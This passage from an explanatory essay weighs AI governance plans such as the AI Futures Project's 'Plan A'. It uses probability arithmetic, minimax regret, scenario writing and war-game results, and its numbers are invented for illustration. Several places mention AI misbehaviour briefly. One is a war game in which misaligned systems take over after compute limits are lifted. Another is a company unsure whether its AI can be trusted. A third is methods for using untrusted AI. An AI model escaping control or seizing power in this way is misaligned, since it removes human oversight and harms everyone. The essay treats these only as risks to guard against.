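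0.99^70 ≈ 0.49

At 95 percent each, it would be under 3 percent.

AI safety plans have the same weakness. One critic counts eight conditions that Google's April 2025 safety plan depends on, and points out that the plan fails if any one of them does. If eight independent conditions each have a 90 percent chance of being met, the chance that all are met is only 43 percent. The critic recommends pursuing several actions that each work under different conditions. If three independent routes each have a 30 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 66 percent (1 − 0.7^3), so several routes that will each probably fail can be better than one plan made entirely of likely steps.

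Google's plan uses more than one measure. Its developers would first try to train models that don't pursue harmful goals, then add safeguards that limit the damage if the training fails. Plan A likewise proposes both remote switches and foreign locations for new data centres.

These calculations assume independence, which is rare in politics. A president who wants to regulate AI makes several conditions easier to meet at once, while one who doesn't can block several routes together. The table shows the effect of such a shared cause. The middle column of the first row assumes an 80 percent chance of a favourable political climate, in which each condition has a 99 percent chance of being met, compared with 54 percent otherwise. The second row assumes a 40 percent chance of a favourable climate, in which each route has a 66 percent chance of succeeding, compared with 6 percent otherwise. The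 average chance is still 90 percent for each condition and 30 percent for each route.

| | Independent | Partly linked | All succeed or fail together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight conditions at 90 percent, all needed | 43 percent | 74 percent | 90 percent |
| Three routes at 30 percent, one enough | 66 percent | 49 percent | 30 percent |

When conditions share a cause, a plan that needs all of them is more likely to succeed, but a set of alternative plans is less likely to include one that works. Plan A, a global halt and a federal licensing law all need a willing American government, so they could all fail for the same reason. A broader set would include something that works without one, such as state laws or methods that let a company get useful work from AI systems it doesn't trust. Alternatives help most when they succeed in different circumstances. If three plans each had a 30 percent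 chance of success and no two could succeed in the same circumstances, the chance that one worked would be 90 percent.

Additional routes may compete for the same staff, money and votes. A good team with a 30 percent chance of succeeding at one project could have only a 10 percent chance at each of three, which would lower the chance of at least one success to 27 percent.

### Why long lists of steps can mislead

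Almost any plan looks hopeless if someone divides it into enough steps and multiplies their probabilities. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. He gave Trump a 50 percent chance at each, or about 2 percent overall. Trump's win doesn't prove the estimate wrong, but the method was flawed because it kept the chance at 50 percent for every stage. A candidate who survives the first three stages is probably stronger than he seemed, so his chances in the next three should rise.

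The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this the *multiple-stage fallacy*. People who make such lists tend to set each probability too low, forget that success at one step makes the next more likely, and leave out ways to the goal that skip a step. Some forecasters used a long list of conditions to argue that transformative AI by 2043 was less than 1 percent likely. A critic replied that they had given less than a 10 percent chance to AI systems learning in parallel, which was already the usual way of training them.

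In 1982 the political scientist Elinor Bowen pointed out a related problem with Pressman and Wildavsky's calculation, which is that officials who fail to get an agreement can often ask again. If each of the 70 agreements has a 95 percent chance and officials get a second attempt with the same odds, the chance of success at each step rises to 99.75 percent, and the chance of completing the programme rises from under 3 percent to 84 percent. Retries take time, however, and officials may not get many if the plan has to take effect before an intelligence explosion.

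Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that three parts of Plan A seem unlikely: a major deal with China, making companies go much slower than they could, and total research transparency, which he thinks is probably the least likely. If each had a 40 percent chance (a number invented for illustration) and they were independent, the chance of all three would be about 6 percent. But a deal with China would probably include slower progress. If a deal made slower progress 90 percent likely, the chance of all three would rise to about 14 percent. Governments might also reach a useful agreement without full transparency, and an estimate for the complete plan leaves out that possibility.

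Forecasters who avoid listing a plan's steps make the opposite mistake and overestimate its chance of success. The psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel found in 1973 that people tend to overestimate the chance that several likely events will all happen. A sensible compromise is to estimate the plan's overall chance first, then estimate the chance of each step assuming the earlier ones have succeeded, and multiply these chances. If the two results are far apart, the forecaster has missed either an obstacle or a way around one.

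### Choosing without agreed probabilities

Sometimes the experts can't agree on the probabilities. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper, Steven Bankes and their colleagues at RAND developed *robust decision making* for such cases and set it out in their 2003 book *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*. Planners have since used the method for problems such as water supply in the Colorado River Basin.

Robust decision making starts with a plan and looks for futures in which it fails, whereas most analysis starts with a forecast and looks for the best plan for it. Analysts use a computer model to test the plan under hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions, and look for what the failures have in common. They then change the plan to address those failures and test it again. They consider probabilities last, by asking how likely a bad future would have to be for a different plan to be the better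 choice.

*Minimax regret*, which the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, is a simpler rule that also works without probabilities. A plan's regret in a given future is how far its result falls short of the best result any available plan would have achieved there. The rule is to choose the plan whose largest regret is smallest.

The table applies both methods to invented figures. Each figure is the number of points by which a plan would reduce the risk, minus any harm from holding back useful AI. In the first two futures, superintelligence is close and China would accept a deal. In the third, it is close but China would refuse, and in the fourth, it is decades away.

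| Plan | Deal would last | Deal would collapse | China would refuse | AI progress is slow | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest laws | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 33 |
| Government capacity | 6 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 29 |
| Slowdown with fast chip growth | 35 | −15 | 0 | −5 | 19 |
| Complete halt | 30 | 0 | 0 | −12 | 14 |
| Slowdown with chip limits | 28 | 3 | 0 | −6 | 8 |
| Capacity first, then a slowdown with chip limits if a warning comes | 22 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 13 |

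The first four rows are rough versions of the four positions on what to aim for. The slowdown with fast chip growth does badly if the deal collapses, as Forethought warns. Someone using robust decision making would notice that failure and try to fix it. Limiting chips loses 7 points if the deal lasts and gains 18 if it collapses.

The new version still does harm if AI progress is slow, because governments would be restricting a technology that wasn't about to become dangerous. The plan in the last row deals with this by delaying the slowdown until there is a warning. In every column, it scores better than having no plan, but officials might miss the warning or act too late. The 22 points are based on about a 73 percent chance that officials act in time, which would earn the full 28 points. Otherwise, the plan earns only the 6 points from better capacity.

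The immediate slowdown with chip limits has the smallest maximum regret, at 8. A government that wanted a plan with no bad outcomes would choose the plan in the last row. If the other three futures are equally likely, the immediate slowdown has the higher expected value only when the chance that a deal would last is above 44 percent. That threshold falls to 30 percent if officials have only a 50 percent chance of acting on the warning in time. Two governments that disagree about which plan to choose should therefore be arguing about how long a deal would last and how good their warnings are.

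Under minimax regret, adding a bad plan to the list can change which of the others wins. Suppose someone proposes sabotaging Chinese AI projects, and that this would be worth 30 points if China refused a deal but −20 in every other future. Its largest regret is 55, so the rule rejects it. But adding it raises the regret of every other plan in the column where China refuses. The immediate slowdown's largest regret rises to 30 and the last row's rises to 25, so the rule now picks the last row instead of the slowdown. Neither plan has changed, which is a good reason not to rely on minimax regret for the final decision.

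Both methods also depend on which futures the analysts include. The table has none in which AI permitted under a deal helps a president become a dictator, and adding one could change the ranking. Water planners have checked their river models against decades of measurements, but nobody has a comparable model of how governments would behave near an intelligence explosion, so a thousand simulated futures could all contain the same mistake. The methods are still useful for finding a plan's weaknesses, even with a small table, but much less useful for proving that a plan is safe.

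### Testing a plan by writing it as a story

The AI Futures Project tests plans by following one or two futures in great detail. *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (Turner and Kokotajlo, 2025) recommends that anyone with an ambitious policy write a plausible story in which the policy makes the world better. At each point, the writer has to ask what happens next and whether everyone is acting in their own interests. For example, if a country would gain by cheating, the story has to include the cheating or explain what prevents it.

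Describing how a plan would unfold can show that it has no content. Someone who calls for AI development to be democratic and multinational may discover, when they try to describe it, that they have no idea who would decide what. It can also reveal missing steps. While writing *AI 2040*, the team had the United States and China agree to a pause, then realized that most of the technology needed to verify it didn't exist. They added a crash programme earlier in the story to build that technology, and changed their advice on what governments should do first.

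Testing a policy against a specific scenario can show that it misses the main problem. Turner and Kokotajlo imagine a company in 2027 that isn't sure whether its most powerful AI system is trustworthy. If it shuts the system down, a Chinese rival two months behind will take the lead. Turner and Kokotajlo can't see how a law making the company liable for damage would help at that point. They accept that such a law could still be useful as part of a larger package, so the test is better suited to plans that claim to solve the whole problem than to modest laws meant to solve a small part of it.

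War games add opponents who try to make the plan fail. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that about 10 of his team's roughly 100 games began with the two governments already interested in something like Plan A. Those games went much better on average than the rest, but some still ended badly. In one, governments limited compute without checking how companies used it. Few researchers could work with advanced AI, so alignment research made little progress. A new administration then lifted the limits, and misaligned systems took over. Kokotajlo thinks something like this happened about twice. In another game, researchers solved alignment, but the American president became a dictator and divided the world with Xi.

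These results are better evidence of how Plan A could fail than of how likely it is to succeed. The players knew they were in a game, there were only about ten games, and they started from an assumption that removed the need to persuade the two governments. Planners also have to take the results seriously. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that in a war game before the Battle of Midway in 1942, a Japanese officer playing the American side ambushed the Japanese fleet from the north and wrecked it. The planners dismissed the result because they decided the Americans couldn't know the fleet was coming, but the Americans did know, and Japan lost the battle.

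A detailed story can also make an unlikely plan feel likely. In a 1983 paper, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described asking one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to suspend diplomatic relations in the coming year. Another group judged the chance of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by the same suspension of relations. The second group gave a higher probability, although two events together can't be more likely than one of them alone. Each detail in *AI 2040* similarly makes the exact story less likely but easier to imagine.

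Detail also gives critics more to attack. According to Hamamoto, James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, doubts that an economy could realistically grow by 50 percent in a year, as it does in the story. He may be right, but the treaty doesn't need that much growth to work. Turner and Kokotajlo compare a scenario to the blueprint a builder submits when bidding for a contract. The client should insist on seeing a blueprint, but shouldn't hire the builder just for submitting one.

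### Having a plan ready for a crisis

According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project released Plan A in the spirit of Milton Friedman's remark that what people do in a crisis depends on "the ideas that are lying around". People who dislike the plan should ask what governments would do in a crisis without it. Even if governments never adopt it, voters could use it as a minimum standard by asking whether a politician's proposal would lead to an outcome at least as good.

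In the financial crisis of 2008, preparation helped the US government act quickly, but it was important that officials had prepared more than one option. In April of that year, two Treasury officials wrote a ten-page plan, "Break the Glass", for rescuing the banks. Its main proposal was to buy their bad mortgage assets. When the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September, the Treasury asked Congress for the money to do this, and Congress approved $700 billion within three weeks. By mid-October the Treasury had decided to put money directly into the banks instead, which the April plan had listed as an alternative.

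Kokotajlo says that experts in Washington know what is politically feasible now but can't predict what will be feasible after a few more years of AI progress. An estimate of 5 to 20 percent for Plan A is mostly a guess about whether that will change. One commenter in the online discussion of Plan A thinks the plan falls short but still wants one ready in case the political will to slow AI suddenly appears. The commenter calls this "playing to our outs", a phrase from card games which means that a player who can win only by drawing a particular card should play as if it is coming. The reasoning is sound when success depends on one lucky event. But someone who prepares only for a future with a cautious president, a cooperative China and an easy solution to alignment is counting on several, and that combination may have almost no chance of happening.

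A simple estimate of the value of preparation is the chance of a crisis multiplied by the difference preparation would make. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance of a crisis serious enough to change policy and early enough to matter. If having a plan ready raises the chance of adoption in that crisis from 10 to 25 percent, it adds 4.5 percentage points to the overall chance of adoption. If each of those points lowers risk by 0.35 points, preparation lowers it by about 1.6 points, more than the invented law from earlier. The reduction falls to about 0.8 points if governments are as likely to dilute or abandon the plan as in the second version of that example. These figures depend heavily on the crisis coming in time, which it usually didn't in the team's war games.

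Hugging Face disclosed the break-in a week after Kokotajlo's team published Plan A, which provided a small test. The evaluator pledges, White House accord and US-China incident channel that followed are all much closer to the modest measures than to Plan A. The break-in may have been too small a crisis to prompt more, or Plan A may have been too large a step for governments that had barely begun to regulate AI.

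Hamamoto describes four smaller, tentative options for domestic rules that the team later published in August. One is a temporary pause on more capable models, and another would have outside assessors enforce a maximum level of risk. A third would require companies to use perhaps 70 percent of their compute for customers and 25 percent for safety research that others can inspect. The last would let companies automate AI research only with older models, such as those that finished training at least nine months earlier. A government could adopt any of these without waiting for China, so they are better suited to a crisis that frightens Washington but not Beijing.

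Other people will have plans ready too, and a crisis can help whoever is best prepared, whether or not their plan fits the problem. Congress passed the Patriot Act just six weeks after the attacks of September 2001, and the law included surveillance powers that the Justice Department had wanted for years. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement thinks that if AI dominates an election, the simplest proposal will win, and that this proposal may be a government takeover of the AI companies.

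The most useful preparation is work that several plans could use. Officials could draft an order to pause large training runs and have lawyers check it, so that they don't have to improvise as they did with the export controls in June. They could also keep an up-to-date list of large data centres and agree with China on how inspectors would confirm that the machines were off. A government that later chose Plan A or a halt could use all of this, and one that chose a short domestic pause could use everything except the agreement with China.
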